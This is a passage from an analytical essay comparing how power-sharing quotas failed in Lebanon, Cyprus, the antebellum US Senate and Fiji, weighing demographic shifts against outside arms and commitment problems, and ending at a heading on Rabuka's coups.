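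The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the umbrella body of the guerrilla groups, moved its main forces to Lebanon after Jordan expelled them in 1970 and 1971. Clashes between the guerrillas and the Lebanese army in 1973 led to another agreement, the Melkart Accord, which also failed to restrain the guerrillas. Sunni leaders and the Lebanese left supported the PLO. The Maronite parties regarded it as a foreign army that had sided with their opponents, and they expanded their own militias. On 13 April 1975, after a shooting outside a church, gunmen of the Kata'ib, the largest Maronite party, attacked a bus carrying Palestinians through a Beirut suburb. The war that followed lasted until 1990.

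In February 1976 President Frangieh offered a reform that Syria had helped to draft. Christians and Muslims would have equal numbers of seats in parliament, which would choose the prime minister, and religious quotas would disappear from all but the top ranks of the civil service. The presidency would remain Maronite. Syria's foreign minister assured Muslim leaders that "Maronite hegemony has fallen", but Kamal Jumblatt, the Druze leader of the left-wing alliance, and two former Sunni prime ministers demanded a weaker president and objected to putting the Maronite claim to the office in writing. The fighting grew worse that spring, and Syria sent in its army to stop Jumblatt and the Palestinians from winning.

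### Numbers or outside arms?

The demographic explanation has had wide support. A report from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, says the war is "largely (and accurately)" attributed to a shift in the country's ethnic balance. Fakhoury reviews work by scholars who blame the quotas themselves, arguing that the quotas could not adjust to population changes and left under-represented communities angrier. She also describes a rival group of scholars who think the system suited Lebanon but was overwhelmed by regional conflict.

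El-Khazen defends the rival view. The Pact had tied a division of offices to a promise about foreign policy. While Arab governments broadly agreed with one another, Lebanese leaders could keep both parts of the bargain. The Arab-Israeli war of 1948 caused no crisis inside Lebanon because Christians and Muslims both supported taking part. In the 1970s, leaders could no longer trade one part for the other. El-Khazen argues that Christian leaders would give Muslims a larger share of power only if Muslim leaders limited Lebanon's commitments to the Palestinians, which they refused to do.

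This resembles the commitment problem, except that a third party held many of the weapons. Even if a Sunni leader had accepted equal seats and kept his word, the Maronites would still have faced Palestinian commanders he did not control. Giving up seats or presidential powers would have left the Maronites weaker against those commanders.

The 1976 offer fits el-Khazen's account less well than he allows. He takes its failure as evidence that domestic reform could no longer settle the war. But the Muslim leaders who rejected the offer had a domestic objection, that it left too much power with a Maronite president. Parliament could not control the president, so equal seats there would have given Muslims less power than they appeared to. El-Khazen also describes the Christian leaders' fears with more sympathy than the Muslims' grievances, and he gives less attention to what the Maronites had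 refused to concede before 1975, when reform would have been easier.

Picard, in *Is the Consociational system reformable?*, replies to the kind of argument el-Khazen makes. She accepts that foreign intervention was decisive in the collapse but thinks it is not a full explanation. Lijphart's theory implies that an outside threat should unite the communities, as French rule did in 1943, but in the 1970s it divided them. She therefore looks for weaknesses in Lebanon's own institutions, including vetoes that had at times paralysed the government since 1968. Her comparison with 1943 is not very strong, though, because both communities wanted the French to leave, whereas the PLO threatened one and was an ally of the other.

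According to Picard, Lijphart himself concluded that outside intervention had set off the war in a system that was already too rigid. *Re-Visioning 'Lebanon'* (Athanasiadis, 2016) likewise traces the collapse to internal and external crises that built up together. This explanation is hard to dispute but leaves unclear how much each cause mattered.

The timing suggests that arms mattered more than demographic change. The ratio of seats in parliament had matched the population less and less for decades without a war, while the Pact broke down within six years of the Cairo Agreement. The fighting also began between Maronite militiamen and Palestinians, who had no seats in parliament and no claim to any. If demographic change alone had been the problem, the war would more likely have started with a Muslim revolt over representation.

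But the population shift probably made the state much less able to cope with the Palestinians. A government in which Muslims had an equal share might have found it easier to send the army against the guerrillas, because fewer Muslims would have seen the army as Maronite. The shift also didn't have to be large to matter. *Population Shifts and Civil War* (Toft, 2007) tested whether changes in the relative size of ethnic groups make civil war more likely, and concluded that war depends more on how groups perceive the distribution of power than on the raw changes. Lebanon had no current census, so Muslims could believe that they were already a large majority and Christians that they were not yet a minority.

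### The Taif Agreement

In October 1989 the surviving members of the parliament elected in 1972 met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed on terms for ending the war, with Syria as guarantor. Picard finds the text not very different from the proposals of 1976, though some 120,000 more people had died by then. In her view, the balance of power inside Lebanon had changed, and the regional situation had changed even more.

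The agreement enlarged parliament from 99 seats to 108 and divided them equally between Christians and Muslims. Christians kept their 54 seats and Muslims gained nine, so Christians lost their majority without any community giving up a seat.

The change to the presidency went further than Frangieh had offered. The Maronites kept the office, but executive power passed to the cabinet. Christians and Muslims also had equal shares of the cabinet, and its major decisions could require a two-thirds vote. The president now had to consult the deputies and appoint the prime minister they preferred, and could no longer dismiss the prime minister at will. The speaker's term rose from one year to four, which strengthened the office held by the Shia.

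Taif's promise to abolish the quotas had no deadline, and its new fixed ratio was probably out of date when the deputies signed it. Picard cites electoral rolls for 2000 on which Christians made up 43 percent of voters, and estimates that put them at 38 to 40 percent of the population. Fanack gives a lower figure of about 34 percent for 2018, and Blog Baladi reports an estimate of about 31 percent for the same period from the Beirut research firm Information International.

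By 2000, the Christian share of seats was at least ten percentage points above the Christian share of residents, up from perhaps seven when the war began. But equal seats did not give Christian voters equal influence. According to Picard, most of the Christian deputies elected in 1992, 1996 and 2000 owed their seats partly to Muslim votes and to the approval of the country's most powerful politicians, so they could not use the veto that their numbers were supposed to give them.

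## Why did Cyprus's 1960 constitution last only three years?

In Cyprus, the two main communities' shares of power did not match their shares of the population from the day the constitution took effect, 16 August 1960, whereas in Lebanon the mismatch developed over three decades. The two Cypriot communities were fighting by December 1963. Turkish Cypriots made up about 18 percent of the population, and uneven growth could hardly have changed that share by a full percentage point in three years.

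Cyprus therefore tests a different claim, that a quota fails if the majority never accepted it and it gives a group more than the group's strength would win.

### What the Turkish Cypriots received

In 1955 Greek Cypriots began an armed revolt against British rule. They wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece, and Turkish Cypriot leaders responded by demanding partition. In February 1959 the Greek and Turkish governments met in Zurich and agreed on independence instead. No Cypriots took part in those talks. Britain and the leaders of both communities accepted the terms in London later that month.

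*Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General* (Galo Plaza, 1965) sets out the terms in detail. It gives the 1960 census count as 442,521 Greek Cypriots, 104,350 Turkish Cypriots, and about 31,000 British residents, Armenians, Maronites and others.

| | Turkish Cypriot share |
|---|---|
| Population | 18% |
| Council of Ministers | 3 of 10 |
| House of Representatives | 15 of 50 |
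| Civil service | 30% |
| Police and gendarmerie | 40% at first, later 30% |
| Army | 40% of 2,000 men |

The Greek Cypriots elected the president, Archbishop Makarios, and the Turkish Cypriots elected the vice-president, Fazil Kuchuk. Either man could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members who voted. Eight of the 50 members could therefore defeat a tax bill. Makarios (1963), in *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*, pointed out that two could do it if only three Turkish Cypriots voted. Nobody could amend the articles that came from the Zurich agreement, which Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed by treaty.

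These shares were well above the Turkish Cypriots' proportion of the population, but it is less clear whether they exceeded the community's strength. The historian Hubert Faustmann argues in *Independence Postponed* that no other arrangement would have been feasible, given how powerful the Turkish side was after 1958. Much of that power belonged to Turkey, which could threaten to invade but could not make Greek Cypriot ministers cooperate from day to day.

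### Posts, soldiers and taxes

The dispute over civil service posts began before independence. Greek Cypriots held more than 78 percent of the posts in 1959. To reduce their share to the 70 percent quota, the government would have had to dismiss people or create jobs it didn't need. Turkish Cypriot leaders wanted the quota met at once, while Makarios wanted to phase it in and appoint only qualified candidates. The two sides agreed to meet the quota within five months of independence. According to Faustmann, the Greek Cypriots did not keep this promise, though the Turkish Cypriot share had almost reached 30 percent by December 1963.

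Both sides could cite the constitution, because it required the 70:30 ratio but only as far as was practically possible. Makarios wrote that many posts had stayed empty because no qualified Turkish Cypriots could be found, even after some departments lowered their entry requirements.

Cyprus never formed its planned army. In August 1961 the seven Greek Cypriot ministers outvoted their three Turkish Cypriot colleagues to require that soldiers from both communities serve together in every unit. Kuchuk would accept mixed battalions but wanted separate companies within them. He vetoed the plan on 20 October 1961, the only time he used that power, according to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, a history from the U.S. Library of Congress. Makarios then said that Cyprus could not afford an army anyway. Both communities formed paramilitary groups instead.

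The quarrel over posts spread to taxation. The colonial tax laws could stay in force only until the end of 1960, and any replacement needed separate majorities. Turkish Cypriot members withheld their votes over the delay in applying the civil service quota, as the legal scholar Christos Papastylianos recounts in *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. The state had no tax legislation for several months, and the members later defeated an income tax bill too. Makarios complained that they had no objection to what the bills contained, which is probably true, since they were using their votes to press the government over the quota.

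The two sides worked around the deadlock. The House passed an income tax for non-citizens only, and each community taxed its own members through its elected chamber. Cyprus then had three income tax systems, which were slow to administer and easy to evade, but the arrangement was lawful and did not cause the state to collapse.

### The municipalities

Neither side could avoid the dispute over municipal government in the five largest towns. Turkish Cypriots had set up their own municipal authorities there in 1958, and the constitution provided that separate municipalities "shall be created". It also required the president and vice-president to decide within four years whether the separation should continue.

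Greek Cypriots feared that separate municipalities would be a first step towards partition. Turkish Cypriot leaders wanted control over their own community and worried that giving up one constitutional right would put the others at risk. Even with goodwill, the municipal boundaries would have been very hard to draw, because Greek and Turkish Cypriots lived and owned property on the same streets. Kuchuk proposed assigning each street to the community that owned more of its frontage. Makarios replied that many Turkish Cypriot owners had Greek Cypriot tenants, and vice versa.

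The two sides came close to a deal on 24 December 1962. The Turkish Cypriot side accepted a one-year trial of joint councils, in which its representatives would control more than a proportional share of the money. At the next meeting Kuchuk reversed his position. Papastylianos cites a historian's finding that British and American officials attributed the reversal to long meetings between Turkish Cypriot leaders and the new Turkish ambassador.

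The old municipal laws were due to expire on 31 December. Turkish Cypriot members of the House proposed a one-year extension, and the Greek Cypriot majority voted it down. The Greek Cypriot ministers then replaced all the municipalities with appointed boards. The Turkish Cypriot chamber passed its own law to preserve the Turkish municipalities.

Both measures went to the Supreme Constitutional Court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president, the German professor Ernst Forsthoff. On 25 April 1963 the court struck down both. By a majority, it ruled that the appointed boards were illegal because the constitution required separate municipalities. It annulled the Turkish Cypriot law because the official gazette had never published it, although Kuchuk had submitted it. The rulings left the towns with no lawful municipal government and the two sides with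 no way to create one.

Forsthoff resigned on 21 May. According to one account, he was angry because Makarios had said he would not follow the court's rulings. But in his resignation letter, Forsthoff did not mention Makarios and complained instead that detectives had been following his assistant everywhere. Both explanations could be true, since he may not have given all his reasons in the letter.

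### The thirteen points and the fighting

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen changes to the constitution. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, unified the municipalities and the courts, and merged the police with the gendarmerie. Turkish Cypriot quotas in the civil service and the armed forces would have fallen gradually to the community's share of the population. Makarios put that share at 18.86 percent, which fits the census if Armenians and Maronites are counted as Greek Cypriots and the British and other residents are left out.

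In return, the vice-president would stand in for the president in his absence, and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president of the House would do the same for its Greek Cypriot president. Makarios would also give up his own veto, which he would rarely have needed because Greek Cypriots held seven of the ten ministries and 35 of the 50 House seats.

Mallinson (2024) writes that the British high commissioner in Cyprus encouraged the proposals. Kuchuk reportedly agreed to consider them, but Turkey rejected them all. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, Turkey did so on 16 December, and several of the proposals would have changed articles that nobody had the right to amend.

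On 21 December police officers killed two Turkish Cypriots, and riots turned into fighting between the communities. On 24 December the 650 Turkish soldiers stationed on the island under a treaty with Cyprus left their camp and took up positions on the edge of Nicosia, the capital. Britain, Greece and Turkey arranged a ceasefire on 29 December, according to UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping force that arrived the following year. The parties then agreed on a neutral zone between the two halves of the city. Papastylianos cites a count of 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots dead by 1 January. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, a quarter of the community, left their villages for enclaves.

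Turkish Cypriots left their government posts. Plaza notes that even without political reasons, the dividing line would have kept the vice-president and the Turkish Cypriot ministers from their offices. The Greek Cypriots went on governing without them. By early 1965 they had created a national guard, introduced conscription, changed the courts and unified the municipalities, carrying out much of the thirteen-point programme without amending the constitution.

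### Who broke the constitution?

In the Greek Cypriot account, the constitution itself and Turkey were to blame. The Government of Cyprus, in *The Cyprus Question a brief introduction*, describes a divisive constitution that gave a minority "extraordinary veto powers" and soon proved unworkable. In its account, Makarios "felt compelled" to suggest changes for discussion, Turkey rejected them outright, and Turkish Cypriot leaders then pressed their people to move into enclaves as a first step towards partition. On 30 December 1963 Kuchuk declared the constitution dead and told foreign reporters, "Call it partition if you like".

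In the Turkish Cypriot account, the constitution could have worked if the Greek Cypriots had tried to carry it out. A statement by the Turkish Cypriot leadership, enclosed in *The Question of Cyprus* (Kuchuk, 1965), described the community as one of two partners in the republic's sovereignty. It said that being more numerous gave the Greek Cypriots no right to take away the Turkish Cypriots' basic rights, and that they had launched an "onslaught" in December 1963 to do so. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that Greek Cypriots saw independence as a springboard for union with Greece.

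The ministry also publishes the text of a secret Greek Cypriot plan, the *Akritas Plan*. It advises asking for constitutional amendments first and hiding the later stages, so that people would believe the amendments were meant to help the state function. This casts doubt on the reasons Makarios gave, though the text alone can't show that he was following the plan. In 1987 a British parliamentary committee concluded that the Greek Cypriot side had inspired or connived at much of the violence.

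Each account leaves out awkward facts. Kuchuk used his veto once in three years, and the civil service quota had almost been met, so the constitution was more workable than the Greek Cypriot account suggests. But Turkish Cypriot leaders blocked taxes to win an unrelated dispute, and they withdrew from the compromise on the towns. The Greek Cypriots were more responsible for the final break. They refused to carry out a binding constitutional provision, even after the court had ruled on it, and then took over the state.

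### Design, imposition or the leaders?

Papastylianos finds that most writers blame either the constitution's design or the way outsiders imposed it. He counts 31 articles that required the consent or participation of both communities, with no way to break a deadlock and no reward for cooperating. Lijphart likewise blames badly designed institutions, rather than power-sharing itself, for the failures in Cyprus and Lebanon. Papastylianos suggests that the neutral presidents of the two highest courts could together have settled the dispute over separate municipalities. But the Constitutional Court ruled clearly in April 1963 that the municipalities had to be separate, and the ruling changed nothing. A better tie-breaking rule would therefore have helped only if the losing side had obeyed it.

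Makarios stressed that the constitution had been imposed, writing that in London he had "no alternative but to sign". But it was imposed on the Turkish Cypriots too, and they saw it as their protection. The two communities probably could not have written a constitution themselves. They could not agree to put this one to a referendum or a vote in the Cypriot parliament, so it came into force under an act of the British Parliament. They left the word "democratic" out of the first article because it might have implied majority rule.

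Papastylianos himself argues that the constitution failed because the leaders misunderstood their offices, or at least did not see them as offices of a common state. Makarios and Kuchuk acted as heads of their communities who happened to hold state posts. In *The role of "smallness" in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963*, he adds that there were few organised parties to offer voters an alternative. The voting rules let one group win every seat in a constituency, and Kuchuk's party won all the Turkish Cypriot seats.

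This explanation is hard to separate from the constitution's design, because a president elected only by Greek Cypriots has little reason to act for anyone else. It also gives too little weight to Turkey. In early 1960 Kuchuk sided with Makarios against British demands for large military bases, until the Turkish foreign minister pressed him to change his position. This episode and Kuchuk's reversal in December 1962 suggest that the two leaders could sometimes cooperate, but that Kuchuk was not free to decide alone.

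### Did the majority ever accept the deal?

There is good evidence that the Greek Cypriot leadership did not accept the agreements behind the constitution as final. On 1 April 1960, months before independence, Makarios told a crowd that the agreements were "a bastion and starting point for peaceful campaigns" and that the struggle for *enosis* (union with Greece) would continue in another form. The views of ordinary Greek Cypriots are harder to judge. In December 1959 Makarios won the presidency with 67 percent of the vote, against a rival whose supporters included people determined to overthrow the agreements. Faustmann reads this as a sign that two-thirds of the voters would have resisted any attempt to abandon the agreements.

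The size of the quotas also explains less than the claim implies. Greek Cypriots resented the 30 percent share of civil service posts but had nearly met it. They refused to compromise on the municipalities, which could give Turkish Cypriots control of territory and strengthen any later attempt at partition. The same fear may explain the dispute over the army, since separate companies would have left each community with its own trained force if the state broke up. Turkish Cypriots, in turn, feared that giving up their vetoes would leave them little means of resisting the next demand.

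A majority's dislike alone has not ended Bosnia's settlement, but the Greek Cypriots also had the means to end theirs. They could pass laws and run the ministries without the Turkish Cypriots, and other countries continued to recognise their government as the government of Cyprus. Breaking the constitution left them in control of the state, but it also gave Turkey a reason to intervene, which it did with air strikes in August 1964 and an invasion in 1974.

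## How did the balance of free and slave states in the US Senate fail?

For about three decades before 1850, American politicians kept the number of states that allowed slavery close to the number that banned it, usually by admitting new states in pairs. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast call this practice the balance rule in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (2010). Every state has two senators, whatever its population, so equal numbers of states gave the South half the votes in the Senate. If Southern senators voted together, a bill they opposed could get no more than a tie. The rule therefore gave the smaller side a veto, as Cyprus's constitution did, but the US Constitution did not require the balance to be kept.

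The arrangement shared power among free citizens, in practice white men, at the expense of the people they enslaved. The number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. They had no vote and no part in the bargain, which existed largely to keep them enslaved. It kept peace only between the free populations of the North and the South.

### The three-fifths clause and the House

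Each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives depends on its population. The Constitution's three-fifths clause counted five enslaved people as three free people for this purpose. This gave slave states extra House seats, although the people they enslaved had no representation. It also gave those states extra votes in presidential elections, because each state has as many electoral votes as it has senators and House members.

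In the 1840 census, the slave states had about 43 percent of the country's people but only a third of its free people. The three-fifths clause gave them 88 of the 223 House seats, compared with about 74 if only free people had been counted.

Even with this help, the South fell further behind in the House as immigrants settled mainly in the North. The table shows the seats Congress allotted after each census.

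| Census | Free states | Slave states | Free states' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 57 | 48 | 54% |
| 1800 | 77 | 65 | 54% |
| 1810 | 103 | 78 | 57% |
| 1820 | 123 | 90 | 58% |
| 1830 | 141 | 99 | 59% |
| 1840 | 135 | 88 | 61% |
| 1850 | 144 | 90 | 62% |

In the Senate, the South kept level until 1850.

| Year | Free states | Slave states | Latest states to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1796 | 8 | 8 | Tennessee |
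| 1819 | 11 | 11 | Alabama |
| 1821 | 12 | 12 | Maine, Missouri |
| 1837 | 13 | 13 | Arkansas, Michigan |
| 1845 | 13 | 15 | Florida, Texas |
| 1848 | 15 | 15 | Iowa, Wisconsin |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 | California |
| 1859 | 18 | 15 | Minnesota, Oregon |

Free and slave states were only loosely paired. Ohio joined as a free state in 1803, and the slave states did not catch up until Louisiana joined in 1812. The slave states were ahead for a time in the 1840s.

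### The Missouri Compromise

The balance became an explicit aim after Missouri asked to join as a slave state when no free territory was ready to join alongside it. In 1819 the House, where northerners had a majority, voted to admit Missouri only if it gradually freed its slaves, but the Senate refused.

Under the compromise of 1820, Maine separated from Massachusetts and joined the Union as a free state to balance Missouri, a slave state. Congress also banned slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′, so both sides knew which territories could become slave states.

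The South's veto in the Senate depended on northern allies as well as on equal numbers. Mittal and colleagues credit the South's equal representation there with blocking the House's terms. But when the Senate first rejected them, in February 1819, Alabama had not yet joined the Union and free states outnumbered slave states 11 to 10. The South won because some northern senators voted with it.

The slave states' veto in the Senate still worked in the late 1840s. The House repeatedly passed the Wilmot Proviso, a ban on slavery in land taken from Mexico, but it failed in the Senate each time (The American Conservative, *No, America Isn’t on the Brink of a Second Civil War*).

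### Calhoun's demand for a permanent veto

In 1850 California wanted to join the Union as a free state, and the South had no territory ready to join as a slave state. On 4 March John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, who was dying, sat in the Senate while a colleague read his last speech, *The Causes by Which the Union Is Endangered*. It argued that the South was discontented mainly because the "equilibrium" between North and South had been lost. In 1790 each had eight states and just under 2 million people. By 1840 the North had 9.7 million people and the South 7.3 million.

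Calhoun counted Delaware as neutral, so by his count the North was already ahead in the Senate. He warned that the North might have 40 senators to the South's 28 by the end of the decade. Counted his way, the actual totals were 36 and 28. Oregon and Minnesota became free states as he expected, but the land taken from Mexico had produced only one new free state by then, not the three he had feared.

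Calhoun said the South would have had no complaint if time alone had caused the shift. He blamed Congress for closing most of the western territories to slavery. He also thought tariffs had moved money north and that immigrants had followed it. Without these policies, he claimed, the South would have matched the North in population. This is doubtful, since immigrants had other reasons to avoid a region where they would compete with enslaved labour.

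In the speech, also published as *The Clay Compromise Measures*, Calhoun called for equal access to the new territories, the return of people who escaped from slavery, an end to antislavery agitation and a constitutional amendment to restore the South's power to protect itself. He called California the "test question". If the North admitted it, he would conclude that the North meant to destroy the balance for good.

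Calhoun did not spell out the amendment, but his political theory suggests what he had in mind. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published after his death, he contrasted a numerical majority, which counts all votes together, with a concurrent majority, which requires each major interest to consent separately. The concurrent majority is the mutual veto of a consociational system. In a companion work he suggested that the United States should have two presidents, one for each section, who would both have to approve every act of Congress.

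An amendment of this kind would have protected the South no matter how many free states joined the Union. The obvious danger was deadlock. Calhoun replied that juries usually reach unanimous verdicts because they have to. But a government can't disband like a jury when it fails to agree, because it still has to collect taxes, a problem Cyprus faced.

Calhoun's theory also leaves out enslaved people, who made up about a third of the South's population and had the most at stake. If every major interest deserved a veto, they had a stronger claim to one than the slaveholders did.

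A week later, on March 11, 1850, Seward challenged the idea that the Union rested on two equal classes of states. The historical record supports him. Slavery still existed in nearly every state when the framers wrote the Constitution, so they could not have balanced eight free states against eight slave states.

Congress admitted California that September. In exchange, the South got a stronger Fugitive Slave Act, and settlers in New Mexico and Utah could decide whether to allow slavery. The act used federal power inside northern states to recover people who had escaped slavery. Gideon Welles, later Lincoln's navy secretary, called it a "consolidating measure", according to the Essential Civil War Curriculum. Southern leaders wanted the federal government both to protect slavery and to leave it alone.

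### Kansas, Dred Scott and Lincoln

The South's best hope of another slave state was Kansas, which lay north of the 1820 line. In 1854 Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois and other Democratic leaders passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which repealed the ban on slavery there and let settlers decide. Bates, Greif and colleagues (2000), in *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, call the act the Democrats' biggest political blunder between 1828 and 1860, and explain it as an attempt to restore the balance. Their claim that historians never ask why Douglas gave way to the South is unfair, because historians have long debated his interest in a western railway, his presidential ambitions and his belief in letting settlers choose.

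The Kansas-Nebraska Act helped to destroy the Whigs, one of the two parties with support in both sections. The Republicans, who opposed the spread of slavery and had almost no Southern support, took their place in the North. Proslavery and antislavery settlers fought each other in Kansas. In 1858 the Democrats tried to admit Kansas as a slave state under the Lecompton constitution, amid allegations of voter fraud, but the House would not accept the constitution.

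In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. This was a major legal victory for slaveholders, but it did not restore the balance, because a territory needed slaveholding settlers to become a slave state, and the 1860 census counted only two enslaved people in Kansas.

Abraham Lincoln, a Republican, won the 1860 presidential election with 180 of the 303 electoral votes, none of them from a slave state. The free states together had 183, more than the 152 he needed. Northern voters could have chosen a president without the South long before 1860, since the North already led by 52 electoral votes in 1850, by Calhoun's count. They had not done so because the main parties needed to keep their supporters in both sections.

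### Why equal numbers might have kept the peace

In *American Civil War Project*, the political scientist Barry Weingast makes the best-known argument that the balance rule held the country together. He claims that the South would join the Union only if slavery was safe. The Constitution offered some protection by leaving property law to the states and including the three-fifths clause. Weingast thinks that this would not have been enough against a determined antislavery coalition, and that the Senate veto made the promise to protect slavery credible.

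The veto worked partly by discouraging northerners from proposing antislavery laws. Suppose a northern party would gain 10 units of benefit if such a law passed, but would lose 3 by proposing it because its southern allies would leave. If the South can block the law, the party only loses the 3, so it does better not to propose it. If the South can't block it, the party gains 7 overall.

Mongin (2018), in *Analytic Narratives*, explains the models behind the argument, one of which has three regions: a farming South, a commercial Northeast and a Northwest with the deciding votes. The Northwest is closer to the South on economic questions but closer to the Northeast on slavery, so the South's alliance with the Northwest is safe only while slavery stays off the agenda. In two further models, a Southern veto blocks the deal that the Northeast and Northwest would otherwise make.

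The balance could last only if both sections kept adding states at the same rate. By the 1850s, according to Weingast, the cotton boom had raised the price of slaves so much that slavery was no longer profitable in the West. Mass immigration was enlarging the North's population, and the voters who decided national elections had less sympathy for the South. In Mongin's summary, keeping the balance would have required the slave economy to expand further than was feasible.

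### Secession as preventive action

Lincoln opposed the spread of slavery but promised to leave it alone where it already existed. Weingast paraphrases the offer as "we're taking away your credible commitment, but don't worry, you can trust us". Even if Lincoln kept his word, he could not bind the next president. This is the commitment problem again, and the South, as the declining party, seceded as a preventive action.

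Seven states seceded between December 1860 and February 1861, before Lincoln took office, even though they still had considerable power to obstruct him. Alexander Stephens, later the Confederacy's vice-president, told Georgia's legislators in November 1860 that Lincoln's opponents would have majorities in both houses of Congress. If the seceding states had feared only what Lincoln could do at once, they could have stayed and outvoted him.

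The South's long-term position was also less desperate than Weingast's account implies. Three-quarters of the states must approve a constitutional amendment, so the 15 slave states could have blocked an amendment abolishing slavery until the Union had 60 states. But a Republican government could still have hurt slavery by keeping it out of the territories, appointing judges who would overturn *Dred Scott*, and using federal jobs to build a party in the slave states along the northern border.

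Many white Southerners who owned no slaves also feared that if slavery could not spread, the Black population within the South's existing borders would come to outnumber them and revolt. *The South cannot recede … She must fight for her slaves* treats this fear as central to secession. Southern senators could not prevent this second expected shift in strength by blocking bills.

Preventive action explains the other slave states less well. All 15 had lost parity in the Senate, but eight did not secede that winter. Four of those seceded only after Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861 and Lincoln called for troops, and the other four never did. The states that seceded first generally had larger enslaved populations, so how much a state stood to lose mattered as well as the shift in power.

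In March 1861 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred it from interfering with slavery in the states, and Lincoln said he did not object. None of the seven states that had seceded came back. Weingast could reply that a written promise was worth little without the votes to defend it. But the offer also came after these states had formed their own government, and it did not give them new territory for slavery.

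Fear of a later shift may have influenced Lincoln too. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva summarises Paul Poast's argument that Lincoln at first relied on a naval blockade, then decided to invade partly to stop Britain from recognising the Confederacy. Recognition would have made the South harder to defeat. This can explain why Lincoln changed his strategy, but not why the fighting began, because the Confederates had already fired on a federal fort by then.

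### Was the balance rule really what mattered?

Weingast published his argument in *Analytic Narratives*, a 1998 book that used game theory to explain historical events. In *Rational Choice History*, Elster (2000) called the project a case of "excessive ambition". He argued that such explanations need independent evidence of what people wanted and believed, and that they leave too little room for emotion. He also warned against treating a large group as one calculating person.

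Calhoun's speech partly answers this objection. A leading Southern politician argued openly that the balance protected his section, and the Charleston Mercury's *Mr. Calhoun's Speech* passed the argument on to readers in South Carolina. The evidence is weaker for northern Democrats. Weingast's argument requires that they supported the Kansas-Nebraska Act to restore the balance, but they had several other possible motives. Elster's warning about groups also applies, since the slave states disagreed over whether to secede.

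The sociologist Theda Skocpol complained that Weingast had left out many causes of the war. Bates and colleagues, who include Weingast, accept this but reply that the balance rule underlies many of the causes historians treat separately. Their reply works best for Kansas, but it doesn't explain why so many northerners had come to oppose slavery.

Historians who emphasize the morality of slavery can explain why people cared about the balance between free and slave states in the Senate. The National Interest's *Reinvestigating the Origins of the Civil War* describes how northern opposition to slavery grew as more people escaped and told their stories. After 1850, northerners could also see federal officers seizing people in their own towns. According to a blog summary by edwinckler, the historian John Ashworth goes further and believes the nature of slavery, regional economic trends and the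 leaders' ideologies made the war virtually inevitable.

Other scholars emphasise party politics. Mongin cites the traditional view that the Democratic Party kept the peace for decades by holding northern and southern interests together. He also describes William Riker's thesis that some northeastern politicians raised the issue of slavery after 1830 because it could split that alliance. Schofield (2009), in *Lincoln and the Civil War*, argues instead that rapid changes in ordinary voters' beliefs can destroy a stable political order.

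The dates fit the party explanation better than the simplest version of Weingast's. The South lost parity in the Senate in 1850, 11 years before the war began. In those years the Senate still passed the Kansas-Nebraska Act and voted to admit Kansas as a slave state, because northern Democrats supported the South. Southern leaders broke up the Union only after a party that didn't need southern votes won the presidency.

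But parity would have mattered most at that point. With half the Senate guaranteed, the South could have lost its northern allies and still blocked antislavery laws. By 1860 it had 30 of the 66 senators and no realistic prospect of catching up, so it needed help from northern politicians whose own voters were turning against slavery. Population growth had given the North enough votes to govern alone many years earlier, but there was no party willing to do so until the dispute over slavery produced one.

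## When do groups that expect to lose their position strike first?

The slave states that seceded in 1860 and 1861 had to raise an army afterwards. In Fiji in 1987 and Burundi in 1993, the group that lost an election still controlled the army, so its soldiers could overthrow the new government. They did so after a month in Fiji, and in Burundi they killed the new president within four months of his taking office.

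A group may expect to lose its position because its share of the population is falling, its rivals are winning more votes, or it is about to lose control of the army. The two cases help to separate these fears because the share of the population belonging to the group that struck was not falling in either country.

### Equal seats in Fiji

From 1879 the British colonial government brought some 60,000 labourers from India to work on Fiji's sugar plantations. By the 1960s their descendants, the Indo-Fijians, outnumbered indigenous Fijians. But indigenous clans owned more than 80 percent of the land, and the army was overwhelmingly indigenous, as Cottrell and Ghai explain in *Between Coups*.

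The 1970 constitution gave each community 22 of the 52 seats in the House of Representatives. The other eight went to "general voters", mostly Europeans and people of mixed descent. According to the Commonwealth, each community elected only 12 of its 22 members by itself, and voters of all communities chose the other ten.

| Census | Indigenous Fijians | Indo-Fijians | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 42.4% | 50.5% | 7.0% |
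| 1976 | 44.2% | 49.8% | 6.0% |
| 1986 | 46.0% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| 1996 | 51.1% | 43.6% | 5.3% |

Indigenous Fijians and Indo-Fijians had equal numbers of seats, but indigenous politicians had more power because general voters usually sided with them, and together the two groups had 30 seats. The Alliance Party, which indigenous chiefs had founded, governed from 1970 to 1987 under Ratu Sir Kamisese Mara. In the first election after independence, it won 83 percent of the indigenous vote and about 24 percent of the Indo-Fijian vote.

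The Alliance then lost much of its Indo-Fijian support, partly because of government policies that favoured indigenous Fijians. In 1977 the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party won exactly half the seats. The governor-general offered its leader the premiership, but the party hesitated for several days and he asked the Alliance to govern instead. Cottrell and Ghai suspect that if the National Federation Party had taken office, Fiji might have had its first coup ten years earlier.

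### Rabuka's two coups

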